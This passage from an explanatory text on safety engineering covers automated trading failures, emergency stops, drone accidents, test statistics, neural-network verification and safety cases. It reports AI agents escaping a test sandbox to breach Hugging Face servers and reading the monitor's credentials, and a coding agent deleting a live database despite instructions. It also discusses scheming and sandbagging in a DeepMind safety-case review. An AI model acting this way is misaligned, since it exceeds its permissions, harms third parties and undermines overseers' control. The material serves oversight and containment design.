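| Laws of war | No explicit rule, but people must judge whether the attack is lawful | Targets, area, duration and precautions | The state, and individuals who commit crimes |
| Directive 3000.09 | No, if the level of judgement is "appropriate" | Targets, time, area and operating conditions | Commanders and operators under existing law |
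| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Only for remote biometric identification | Limits and oversight that suit the risk | Providers and users can face fines; other laws govern compensation |
| UN Regulation 157 | No, but a driver must be available to take over | Roads, speeds and emergency responses | National law decides |

Responsibility is hardest to assign when everyone followed the rules and the machine still made a mistake. A war crime generally requires intent or knowledge, so a commander who set reasonable limits may have committed no crime if the weapon hits a school. The state may still be responsible. The UN human rights office has raised concerns about this lack of accountability. The June memorandum keeps commanders and agency heads accountable for meeting their legal obligations, but it does not specify how to divide blame between a commander and a supplier whose model failed.

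Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 needs further regulations before it takes full effect. Under the Act, the person in the driving seat is immune from prosecution for how the car drives while an authorised system is in control. The company that obtained the authorisation becomes responsible to the regulator for the car's driving, and an earlier law lets victims claim from the car's insurer. The Act also aims for automated cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, a stricter benchmark than the average driver used in Waymo's crash comparison.

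## Stopping a fast system and limiting the damage

The run-time monitors described earlier prevent single unsafe actions, but a system can satisfy every rule and still fail through thousands of actions that each look acceptable, such as small trades. The harm then depends on how long the failure lasts.

### The damage arithmetic

The earlier estimate of how many actions a system takes before a correction also works for damage:

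Damage ≈ damage per minute × minutes needed to notice, decide and stop

Suppose a faulty program loses $1 million a minute. If its owners take 4 minutes to notice, 5 to agree to stop it and 1 to disconnect it, they lose $10 million. If the program were ten times as fast, they would have to do all this in one minute to keep the loss at $10 million.

The formula applies to damage that builds up steadily. If the damage doubles every minute, as it can when a fault spreads from computer to computer, stopping one minute earlier roughly halves the total.

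### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012 the American broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes of unintended trading, or roughly $10 million a minute. The US Securities and Exchange Commission traced the loss to a mistake in installing software in its order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying the findings.

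Knight's order-routing program split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. Its eight servers still held code called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight moved the function that signaled to Power Peg that an order was complete, and did not retest the code. In 2012 it wrote new code that reused the switch that had activated Power Peg. A technician copied the new code to seven servers but missed the eighth, and nobody checked the work. When the market opened, the switch activated Power Peg on the eighth server, which kept sending orders for shares that Knight had already bought or sold.

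The router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades, or nearly 19,000 per order. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold short another $3.15 billion of shares, which it did not own. Knight accounted for more than half of all trading in 37 stocks whose prices moved by over 10 per cent, so other investors also traded at distorted prices.

Knight had a chance to prevent this. Starting at 8:01 a.m., 89 minutes before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. Acting on one before the market opened would have cost Knight almost nothing, because the faulty code had not yet started trading.

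Once trading began, senior staff soon noticed that a large position was building up, but they could not quickly tell where it came from because the account combined positions from several sources. Their monitoring screen did not display the account's limit or raise automatic alerts, and its figures fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight also had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system, so engineers searched for the cause while the router kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated Power Peg on those servers too.

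The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to the software that sent orders. The unwanted positions reached a total of $6.65 billion. If they grew at a steady rate, they grew by about $2.5 million a second, so a working limit would have stopped the router within the first second. Knight's final loss was about 7 per cent of the positions, so a $2 million position might have cost it around $140,000. The account also held legitimate positions and may have needed a higher limit, but even a $145 million limit would have kept the loss to about $10 million at the same ratio.

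### The market-access rule

US law already required such limits. The SEC had adopted its market-access rule, Rule 15c3-5, in November 2010. Under the rule, a broker with direct access to an exchange must have controls that block:

- orders that would take a customer or the broker itself past a preset credit or capital threshold
- orders outside appropriate limits on price or size
- orders that appear to be duplicates.

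The broker must review the controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply.

The controls have to act before an order leaves the broker, because a program that counts only completed trades is always slightly behind. At Knight's rate, a one-second delay in the reports would have let the position grow by another $2.5 million, more than the account's limit. Where Knight did limit its trading groups' positions, it didn't count orders that had been sent but not yet filled.

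The rule requires appropriate thresholds but lets each broker choose the numbers. Small and large firms can therefore set different limits, but compliance depends on how seriously a firm examines itself. Knight's staff listed their existing controls, confirmed that they worked as intended and concluded that the firm complied. They did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned. The chief executive then signed a certificate that Knight had "processes" to comply, which is weaker than certifying that the controls complied.

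In October 2011, one of Knight Capital's trading desks mistakenly used test data to generate live price quotes, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight corrected that desk's system but did not check whether other systems could also send erroneous orders. After the 2012 failure, it paid a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the market access rule. A regulator could learn more by watching a firm's limit block a bad order in a test than by reading a certificate.

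### Ways to stop, in the order they act

A fast system needs several means of stopping, because each works on a different timescale and can fail in a different way:

| Means | What it does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Rate limit | Refuses actions that come too quickly | Damage continues at the permitted rate |
| Limit on total exposure | Refuses any action that would take the total past a set amount | Someone has to measure the right total |
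| Circuit breaker | Halts all activity when a measurement crosses a threshold | A harmless event may trigger it |
| Revoked permissions | Makes other systems reject the faulty system's requests | Any forgotten password or key still works |
| Manual stop | Lets a person halt the system for any reason | People need time to notice and decide |
| Safe state | Holds the system where it does no further harm | It may last only a short time |
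| Rollback | Restores an earlier version of the software or data | Some effects are permanent, and the old version may be faulty |

A rate limit slows the damage a system can do, while a limit on total exposure caps the damage however long people take to stop it. Suppose a payments program may send ten payments a minute of up to £1,000 each. If it goes wrong in the evening and nobody notices for 12 hours, it can send up to £7.2 million. An additional limit of £50,000 in any 24 hours would cap the loss over those 12 hours at £50,000.

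The organization that receives a program's instructions can revoke its permission to act, even if the program has stopped responding to its owner. For example, an exchange can refuse a broker's orders, and a bank can cancel the key that a program uses to send payments.

The manual stop is for failures that the automatic limits do not catch. Staff can use it quickly only if they have the authority to do so before finding the cause. A broker could instruct its staff to disconnect any system whose trades they cannot explain within 60 seconds, and to investigate afterwards. At Knight's rate of loss, the broker would still lose $10 million in that minute, so it would still need the automatic limits.

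Rollback should usually come last, after operators have disconnected the system. Knight Capital's engineers restored older code while its order router was still connected to the market, which spread the fault. If they had disconnected the router first, they could have tested the older code safely.

Operators also need a way to restore data that a system changes or deletes. Ghanem describes a 2025 case in which an AI coding agent deleted a company's live database despite instructions to make no changes. The data survived because the platform had kept a snapshot, a copy saved earlier. Ghanem concludes that, once the instruction had failed, the outcome depended on whether someone could reverse the action. However, a snapshot cannot recover a payment that the recipient has spent or undo the disclosure of a confidential message.

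### When switching off is dangerous

Stopping a trading program prevents new trades, but the owner still holds whatever it bought. In physical systems, switching the system off can cause an accident. An aircraft in flight needs a fallback such as the circling manoeuvre described earlier. An insulin pump that may be giving an overdose should stop at once, but within hours its user will need insulin from another source. A ventilator must not stop even for a few minutes if the patient cannot breathe unaided, so its safe state might be a fixed breathing rhythm with a loud alarm.

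In a power grid, a safe action in one place can cause harm in another. Suppose three similar lines supply an area, each carrying 300 megawatts with a maximum of 400. If a relay disconnects one line, the other two have to carry 450 megawatts each. Their relays may then disconnect them to prevent damage, and the area loses its supply even though every relay protected its own line correctly. Grid operators therefore try to keep enough spare capacity to cover the loss of any one line. In this example, they would limit each line to about 266 megawatts.

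A description of a safe state should include how long it lasts and what has to happen before it ends. For an insulin pump, "stop the pump and sound an alarm" is incomplete until the designer has worked out who will hear the alarm and how soon they can bring insulin.

### Keeping the stop separate

A stop command may not work if the faulty program has to process it, because the program may have frozen or may be ignoring commands. Ghanem argues similarly that an attacker who has compromised a system has also compromised every check that runs on it, so only a control outside the system still works. A simple independent device can trigger that control instead of a person, provided someone is responsible for setting the device's thresholds and deciding to trust it.

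One such device is a watchdog timer, which the main controller must signal at regular intervals, perhaps every tenth of a second. If the signals stop, the timer cuts the power or switches to a backup. This catches a frozen controller but not one that sends its signals on time while doing the wrong thing. Knight's router would have kept sending its signals throughout the 45 minutes. A separate program that compared the shares leaving the router with the shares customers had ordered would have caught the error, and the SEC cites this comparison as an example of a control Knight lacked.

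The same separation matters for power, networks and passwords. If an emergency stop command travels over a network that the failing system can overload, it may arrive too late.

### A drone boat out of control

In June 2025 the captain of a small towing boat could see that a US Navy drone boat was out of control but had no way to stop it. He was towing the drone out of Channel Islands Harbor in California for a test when its engine started. The drone accelerated past his boat and capsized it, according to DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*. A Navy spokesperson attributed the accident to an "inadvertent command".

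An extract from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, reproduced in Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled* (2026), gives more detail. An operator on the dock had accidentally released the lock meant to keep the drone's autonomous mode off. In that mode, the drone had to stay 80 metres from every other object, but a rope still tied it to the towing boat. Its instructions did not cover being towed, a kind of gap that people would fill with common sense. After throwing the captain into the water, the drone turned back towards him at speed, and another captain steered his boat between them.

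By this account, a third boat pulled the captain out about three minutes after the drone first lurched forward. The Navy credited emergency responders with the rescue. The captain escaped serious injury, but this depended on other people being close enough to help. At 10 metres per second, a drone covers 80 metres in eight seconds, so a rescuer farther away might have arrived too late.

The Navy halted the exercise for a safety review. The drones later received a physical button to block accidental commands and a clearer display of their mode. Both changes make an unintended start less likely. To stop a drone faster once it has started, the towing captain would also need his own control, such as a wireless stop switch or a quick release for the rope. Reuters reported that weeks later, in a separate test that summer, one drone boat hit a stalled one and vaulted over its deck.

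### The intrusion at Hugging Face

Noticing took far longer in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were supposed to stay inside an isolated test environment. Metz and Stone, in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, give most of these dates:

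| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May | By this date, OpenAI's models have reached the open internet, and an internal team notices |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, but on-call staff let the test continue |
| 11–13 July | The intrusion at Hugging Face is at its height |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was responsible |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the attack affected its data |
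| 19 July | An internal alert at OpenAI reports unusual activity |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents were responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces this publicly |

Constantin (2026) reports the June alert and the scale of the intrusion in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took complete control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories, much of it within 13 hours. An independent analysis by METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, found that about 700 agents took part. OpenAI said the intrusion did not affect its own customer data, products or services, according to Avcioglu (2026) in *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents*.

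OpenAI identified its agents about a week after the intrusion ended. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* gives a longer figure because it counts from the start. Hugging Face had already stopped the attack on its own, two days after detecting it. A victim with weaker defences might have had to wait for OpenAI.

Even a daily check on the agents might have been too slow. If 13 hours of activity starts at a random time, there is a 46 per cent chance (11/24) that it will finish before the next daily check. An automatic alert can arrive in time, but it helps only if it leads to a stop. The June alert came two weeks before the intrusion, and the staff who received it decided that the test could continue. OpenAI later acknowledged that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but noted that this was easier to see in hindsight.

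A safer default would be to pause the test after such an alert until someone has explained it. Suppose each pause costs $100,000, and pausing after a genuine warning prevents an intrusion that would cost $50 million. Pausing is then worthwhile if more than one alert in 500 is genuine. This rule suits a research test because the test can usually resume the next day, unlike a ventilator or a missile defence.

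The agents had also read 956 stored passwords and keys inside OpenAI, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. An agent with those credentials might be able to disable the tool, although this does not show that these agents did. The monitor and the stop mechanism should therefore use credentials that the tested system cannot reach.

After the intrusion, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the unreleased model involved, cut off researchers' access to it, and introduced stricter controls that it expected to slow its research (OpenAI, 2026). Metz and Stone report that software now pages researchers and security engineers when a model takes dangerous actions. This should help people notice sooner, but whether it shortens the whole response depends on what they are allowed to do once paged and what the model can do in the meantime.

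### Fast systems that fail together

Limits on a single system cannot always prevent a failure caused by several systems interacting. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell sharply and largely recovered within about half an hour. The main official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by staff of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission.

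Investors were already nervous about economic news from Europe, and buyers were becoming scarce. At 2:32 p.m., an investment firm began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts worth more than $4 billion. These contracts are futures whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the firm used an algorithm that aimed to sell 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

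That rule is based on the assumption that high volume means many people want to buy. If others trade 10,000 contracts in a minute, the algorithm sells 900 in the next. But high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, began passing the same contracts among themselves. If this raises the volume to 50,000, the algorithm sells 4,500, even though no more investors want to own the contracts. In one 14-second period, these traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts but increased their combined holdings by only about 200.

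The fall spread to other markets within minutes, as traders who profit from price differences sold shares to match the cheaper futures. According to ForexLive (2010), New York Stock Exchange price quotes for 1,665 securities were delayed by 5 to 20 seconds or more for over five minutes. Many trading firms' programs paused because prices had moved too far or the data looked wrong. Pausing was sensible for each firm, but together the pauses removed many of the remaining buyers. Finextra's *Flash in the pan?* summarises the official findings on this withdrawal, which led some securities to trade at absurd prices, including a few shares that sold for a cent.

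At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the futures exchange stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed and then began to recover. Five seconds is too short for most people to reassess a market, though long enough for programs to place new orders. The timing suggests that the pause helped, but one event cannot show what would have happened without it. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60 per cent away from earlier levels. This rollback left thousands of less extreme trades in place.

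### The dispute over the cause

WatersTechnology describes the seller as the trigger. But in the statement *Crash Cart*, Chilton (2010), a commissioner at the futures regulator, argued that there was "no one culprit" because the market was already fragile. CME Group, which runs the futures exchange, objected more strongly. It pointed out that the seller accounted for less than 9 per cent of the volume while it was selling, and that more than half of its trades took place while prices were rising.

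In 2015 US authorities accused Navinder Sarao, a trader working from his parents' home in London, of contributing to the crash with large sell orders that he intended to cancel. He pleaded guilty in 2016 to fraud and to this practice, known as spoofing. His plea does not establish how much his orders contributed to that day's fall.

The speed of the large sale probably mattered. The same firm had previously taken more than five hours to sell as many contracts, but in the flash crash it took about 20 minutes. Yet a limit on that one algorithm would not have protected the market from a different seller, or from a rumour that made everyone sell at once. If an ordinary order can cause a crash when buyers are scarce, the market needs a safeguard that covers all participants.

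### How trading pauses changed

The United States already had circuit breakers for the whole stock market, but they did not halt trading in the flash crash of May 2010 because the Dow Jones index fell by about 9 per cent and the lowest threshold was 10 per cent. Since 2013, the thresholds have been falls of 7, 13 and 20 per cent in the S&P 500 from the previous day's close. The first two normally stop trading for 15 minutes, and the third ends it for the day. The 2010 fall would have crossed the new first threshold.

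Regulators also introduced pauses for individual shares. From June 2010, trading in a share stopped for five minutes if its price moved 10 per cent within five minutes. This pause began only after the price had moved. A later system, called Limit Up-Limit Down, prevents trades outside a band around the share's recent average price. For most large companies the band is normally 5 per cent either way, so a share that has averaged $40 can trade only between $38 and $42. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading pauses.

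Pausing trading in one part of a connected market can make the rest harder to price. On 24 August 2015, trading was paused nearly 1,300 times. Many of the pauses affected funds that hold a collection of shares, and traders struggled to value a fund when some of its shares were not trading.

### Automated forces and escalation

Some critics fear a military version of the flash crash, in which automated forces respond to each other faster than leaders can intervene. If each side answers the other's move within 5 seconds, they can make 120 moves between them in the 10 minutes a leader might need for a briefing. Hehir argues that autonomous systems could cause accidental conflict in this way, and cites the runaway drone boat. That accident shows people can lose control of a military machine, but it provides little evidence about escalation because no opposing force was there to respond.

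War games provide more direct but limited evidence. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) describes a game about a future conflict in East Asia, run by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. In the game, the speed of the autonomous systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. This makes the danger plausible, but one game cannot show how likely it is. The result also depends on the designers' assumptions about how the machines would behave, and players may take risks that they would avoid in a real war.

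In another experiment, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), language models controlled imaginary countries. All five models tested sometimes escalated, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The models are now old, and each of their turns represented a day, so the experiment provides some evidence about those models' choices but almost none about the effect of speed.

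Automation could also reduce the pressure to escalate. If a defence system destroys every incoming missile, leaders have fewer casualties to avenge and more time to find out whether the attack was deliberate. The risk of escalation is much greater when a machine is allowed to strike back at the other side's territory without approval. A government could let its defences fire at incoming missiles immediately but require a person to approve any strike on the launchers.

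An exchange can pause all trading at once and cancel some trades afterwards, but no operator can halt both sides of a battle or reverse a death. Each government can still limit its own forces, for example by allowing an automated unit a fixed number of shots before a commander has to renew its authority. Decoys could use up this allowance, just as false alarms could use up the hospital software's, so commanders would have to be ready to renew it quickly. Two governments could also agree to report accidental attacks to each other immediately, though a report helps only if it arrives before the other side's automated response.

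## Testing, approval and staged release

Limits and emergency stops reduce the harm from a failure, but someone still has to decide whether to release the system and how much authority to give it. Developers can make this decision in stages, starting with tests that cannot hurt anyone and extending the system's authority as the evidence improves.

### The order of evidence

For the search drone, the stages might look like this:

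| Stage | What the team does | What justifies the next stage | What should return the drone to this stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis | Lists the ways the drone could hurt someone and sets a limit for each | Every hazard has a safeguard and a test | An accident or near miss that was not on the list |
| Simulation | Flies millions of virtual searches, including rare situations | Failure rates stay below the limits | Real flights that differ from the simulator's predictions |
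| Real hardware | Flies over an empty field, with dummies in place of people | Delays, stopping distances and battery use match the simulator | A new motor, camera or battery |
| Silent running | Records what the software would do on real searches while a pilot flies | Experts can explain each disagreement between software and pilot | Retrained software |
| Limited authority | Lets the drone fly itself by day, far from crowds | Enough flights without a broken limit | A broken limit, or more interventions by the safety monitor than predicted |
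| Wider authority | Relaxes one bound at a time | Further flights under each new bound | |

Silent running tests the software in real conditions at almost no risk, but the software's choices don't affect what happens next. If it would have turned left and the pilot turns right, the next picture shows the right-hand path. Comparing the software's choices with the pilot's also misses any mistake that both make.

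The team should write down the pass mark for each stage before testing starts. Suppose an unsafe version has a 10 per cent chance of passing by luck. If the developers submit five such versions and keep whichever passes, the chance that at least one gets through is about 41 per cent (1 − 0.9⁵).

Reducing the drone's authority should require much less evidence than increasing it, because an unnecessary pause usually does less harm than a continuing fault. A single breach of a hard limit is enough to justify a reduction. For more common events, the team can decide in advance how many should trigger one. If the simulator predicts two interventions by the safety monitor in 1,000 flights, the probability of seven or more by chance alone is below one in 200. Seven interventions should therefore lead to a reduction even if nobody was hurt.

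In *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026) propose a similar principle for AI in software engineering, based on 18 interviews with practitioners. They suggest, as a hypothesis for others to test, that the authority an organisation gives to AI should match its ability to check and contain the AI.

### The arithmetic of rare failures

A clean test record is weaker evidence than it looks. If a system fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers usually ask how high p could be while still leaving a 5 per cent chance of a clean record:

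(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05
p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

This value of p is the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate. The approximation 3/n works well for about 30 or more trials.

| Clean trials | Failure rate that the record still allows |
|---:|---:|
| 5 | 45% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% (1 in 100,000) |

The Zurich racing drones finished all five of their one-on-one races, but five finishes alone are still consistent with a failure rate as high as 45 per cent. To show that a system fails less than once in 100,000 trials, testers need about 300,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, they need about 474,000 trials in total.

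The trials must also be independent. Suppose the search drone makes 1,000 flights a day for 300 days, but its failures depend entirely on the day's weather. The team then has 300 independent trials, not 300,000, and has shown only that the weather causes failures on fewer than about 1 per cent of days.

Some targets are far too strict for this kind of test to verify. A software architect for driver-assistance systems told Bosch and colleagues about a target of 10⁻⁸ failures per hour, or one in 100 million hours. To demonstrate that, one car would have to run for 300 million hours, or about 34,000 years, without a failure.

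Testing the parts separately helps, because each part is simpler and engineers can test many at once. A consultant on underwater vehicles in the same study said that a customer's idea of "one-button" operation would need splitting into 250 testable parts. But if each part failed independently once in 100,000 missions, at least one would fail in about one mission in 400. The parts can also interact badly even when each works correctly, so the team still has to test the complete vehicle.

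### RAND's calculation

This argument became prominent in the debate about driverless cars in 2016, when Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND report, how far such cars would have to drive to show that they were safe. They started from the American death rate in 2013, which was 1.09 per 100 million miles. A fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that its rate was no higher. This would take 12.5 years for a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour.

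Other goals require even more driving:

| What the test should show, with 95% confidence | Miles needed for deaths | Miles needed for reported injuries |
|---|---:|---:|
| The rate is no higher than for human drivers, if none occur | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| The rate is 20% lower than for human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million |

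The last row comes from this formula, which also gives the test an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real improvement:

Miles = r × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (H − r))²

Here H is the human rate per mile and r is the car's true rate. Because the formula squares the difference between them, large improvements take far fewer miles to demonstrate than small ones. A car with half the human injury rate would need about 16 million miles instead of 161 million.

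Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove driverless cars safe before release by test driving alone. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) adds that it may be impossible to measure their safety accurately until a great many are on the road.

Larger fleets can now drive some of the distances that RAND calculated. On RAND's assumptions, 10,000 cars would cover 275 million miles in about 46 days. Waymo has driven nearly that far without a driver, and its 271.3 million miles are more than enough to detect a large reduction in injuries. They would show that its death rate is no higher than that of human drivers only if no deaths had occurred, and the right benchmark would be the death rate on the same city streets, not the national average. Waymo also drove these miles after release, so the decision to allow the first driverless trips had to rest on other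 evidence.

Simulation has made it practical to test systems over billions of miles or flight hours. However, the 3/n rule then bounds only the failure rate in the simulator, which may misrepresent real faults, as MonoRace's simulator did with vision errors. Simulation is most useful for finding the conditions that matter, which testers can then check with real hardware.

### Searching for failures on purpose

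Testers can find rare failures sooner by searching for them deliberately. An optimisation program can vary the wind, the light and the positions of people, and keep the changes that bring the drone closest to breaking a rule. It can use the safety margins from temporal logic to measure whether each change has made the situation worse, long before the drone breaks the rule. People can also search by thinking about what an attacker or a careless user might do.

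Such a search shows that failures exist but not how common they are, because 500 recorded crashes may all involve the same gust of wind. Testers can estimate the frequency of failures by combining how often a dangerous condition occurs with how often the drone fails in it.

Suppose strong gusts occur on one flight in 1,000 and the drone crashes on 2 per cent of those flights. Gusts then cause one crash in 50,000 flights (0.001 × 0.02). If the simulator produced gusts at their natural frequency, testers would need about 50,000 flights to see one such crash. If they put gusts into half of 10,000 flights, they would see about 100. They then correct for having made gusts more common:

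Weight of each crash = real frequency / test frequency = 0.001 / 0.5 = 0.002
Crash rate = 100 × 0.002 / 10,000 = 0.00002, or 1 in 50,000

Statisticians call this importance sampling. It gives a precise estimate for the danger the testers knew about, but the other 5,000 flights, in ordinary weather, limit what they can claim overall. Even if none of those flights ended in a crash, the crash rate in ordinary weather could still be as high as about 1 in 1,700 under the 3/n rule, roughly 30 times the rate from gusts. Testers therefore also need many ordinary flights, in case the drone has a weakness nobody thought to look for.

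### What formal verification of a neural network proves

However many inputs are tested, a network may still fail on one that lies between two of them. Formal verification instead proves that the network's output stays within stated limits for every input in a stated range.

Most of the networks that engineers verify contain nodes that output either zero or their input, whichever is larger. A very small network shows how a proof works. It has one input x, between 0 and 1, and two nodes:

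A = max(0, 2x − 1)
B = max(0, 1 − x)
Output = A + B

Suppose the output must never exceed 1.5. Neither node can exceed 1, so a first estimate puts the output at no more than 2, which is too loose to prove the limit. The verifier therefore splits the range in half. When x is below 0.5, A is zero and B is at most 1, so the output is at most 1. When x is above 0.5, A is at most 1 and B is at most 0.5, so the output is at most 1.5. The two halves cover every input, so the output never exceeds 1.5.

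The work of verifying a network can grow exponentially with its size. With 300 nodes, each either on or off, there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations (2³⁰⁰), so a practical verifier has to rule out large groups of them at once.

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes the formal verification of an experimental version of ACAS Xu, the collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system's lookup table needed more than 2 gigabytes of memory, so researchers had trained 45 small networks, each with 300 nodes, to imitate it in less than 3 megabytes. Each network used the distance, directions and speeds of two aircraft to score five pieces of advice: no turn needed, or a weak or strong turn to either side. Developers had previously tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but these could not rule out a wrong answer in situations that had not been simulated.

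The team checked ten properties, some on many networks and some on only one. One property required the score for "no turn needed" to stay on the safe side of a threshold when the other aircraft was far away and much slower. The verifier proved this for 41 networks in about 110 hours of computing and ran out of time on the other four. It also found an input for which one network's advice did not match the original table, and the developers planned to correct this by retraining.

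Another property failed on 35 networks, but the team accepted the behaviour because the networks were designed to favour repeating their previous advice. A proof can therefore fail because of a badly chosen requirement as well as a bad network.

Even a successful proof covers only the property that someone specified. The ten properties concerned individual pieces of advice, not whether two aircraft would stay apart over a whole encounter. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) examined complete encounters and found collisions, even under favourable assumptions such as perfect sensors, instant obedience to the advice and another aircraft that flew straight. The researchers could guarantee safety only with stricter assumptions about the speed of the aircraft receiving the advice.

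Verification tools have improved greatly since 2017. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three tools answered all 186 questions about the ACAS Xu networks, with an average time limit of about two minutes per question. They proved 139 properties and found counterexamples to 47. The best tool answered 94 per cent of the 3,373 questions in the main competition, which had 24 sets of problems, up from 16 the previous year (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

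The tools still fail in some harder cases. The best tool solved only 38 of 60 problems in a set that the organisers chose to include difficult ones. The problems concerned networks that developers had trained specifically to make proofs possible. One of those networks classified about 84 per cent of small photographs correctly, but a verifier could prove for only 66 per cent of the photographs that the answer would stay correct if every pixel changed by up to 2 parts in 255.

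The ACAS Xu networks have about 13,000 parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The competition includes an image classifier with 138 million, but proofs about image classifiers usually cover only tiny changes to particular pictures. It also includes two transformers, the type of network behind language models, which their designers shrank to about 70,000 parameters. Commercial language models are hard to verify because they have billions of parameters and because nobody has a formula for "gives no harmful advice" that a verifier could check.

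The verifiers can also be wrong. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one incorrect answer or failed to supply a required counterexample, though the winner did so only once. Ladner and colleagues name a longer-term goal of producing proofs that other software can check. Until such proofs are common, an assessor should ask for matching results from two independently written tools.

### The safety case

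No single method covers everything, so developers need to explain how their evidence fits together. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. For the drone, part of it might read:

- **Claim:** In daylight and winds below 10 metres per second, the drone seriously injures someone on fewer than one flight in 100,000.
- **Argument:** It can injure people only by hitting them or by dropping something on them, and the safeguards against both keep the combined risk below the limit.
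- **Evidence:** The file contains simulations, flight records, a proof for the safety monitor and tests of the battery.
- **Challenge:** The battery gauge may read too high in cold weather.

Safety engineers call such a challenge a defeater. The team has to either answer it, for example with tests in a cold chamber, or narrow the claim to warmer days. If a doubt remains, someone with the authority to accept the risk has to do so explicitly.

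In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), Barrett and colleagues examined Google DeepMind's published safety case for its language model Gemini 2.5 Pro. DeepMind claimed that the model could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals. It argued that the model would have to understand its own situation and be as stealthy as the most skilled people to do so, and that tests had shown it lacked the necessary abilities. Six reviewers spent about one day a week on the case for three months.

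Software can cause severe harm without stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. Neither that failure nor the one in Knight Capital's trading router involved concealment. In both cases, a mistake reached powerful systems because ordinary checks failed.

DeepMind's case also relied on a comparison with employees, whom normal oversight has usually stopped from doing severe damage. Barrett and colleagues found little evidence for this and considered the comparison weak. An AI system can act faster and on a larger scale than an employee, copies of it can make the same mistake at the same time, and it can produce more than people can review. Its supervisors may also suffer from automation bias, tiredness from too many alerts, or manipulation by the model. The published case did not describe the oversight in enough detail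 for the reviewers to judge whether it addressed these problems.

Their other main criticism was that DeepMind relied only on tests of the product. The tests gave moderate support to the claim that the model performed poorly on those particular tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked the abilities in real use. DeepMind had also not ruled out sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power require evidence about how an organisation builds, changes and monitors its systems, as well as product tests. Knight Capital would have lost the money even if its new code had passed every test, because the mistake was in the installation.

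The review has limits. The reviewers set out to show that the system was unsafe, had little contact with DeepMind, and could not tell whether the company had used the case to decide on release or had published it as research. They applied the standard for a release decision, which may be too strict for an exploratory paper. DeepMind had also identified several of the weaknesses. But some objections hold under either standard. DeepMind did not define "severe harm" or state clearly who would use the model and with what tools, and nobody can determine whether the claim is true without those details.

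### Changes after approval

A safety case describes a particular system in particular conditions, and both can change. DeepMind's argument relies on the absence of certain abilities, and Barrett and colleagues point out that AI developers are actively trying to improve some of them. They recommend that a safety case state how long it remains valid and what observations would invalidate it.

Software updates are the most frequent change. A proof about a neural network applies only to the exact network that engineers checked, so retraining voids it. Test records lose some of their value too. Kalra and Paddock warned that as cars improve, it will take many millions of miles to verify each change in their performance. Developers can avoid starting from nothing by running the old and new versions on the same recorded cases:

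Failure rate of new version ≤ failure rate of old version + share of cases in which they act differently

If the old and new versions differ in one case in 10,000, the update could add at most one failure in 10,000 cases. That maximum exceeds a limit of one in 100,000, but engineers can examine the differing cases individually. The method works only for cases like those on record, and it cannot show what would have happened after a different action.

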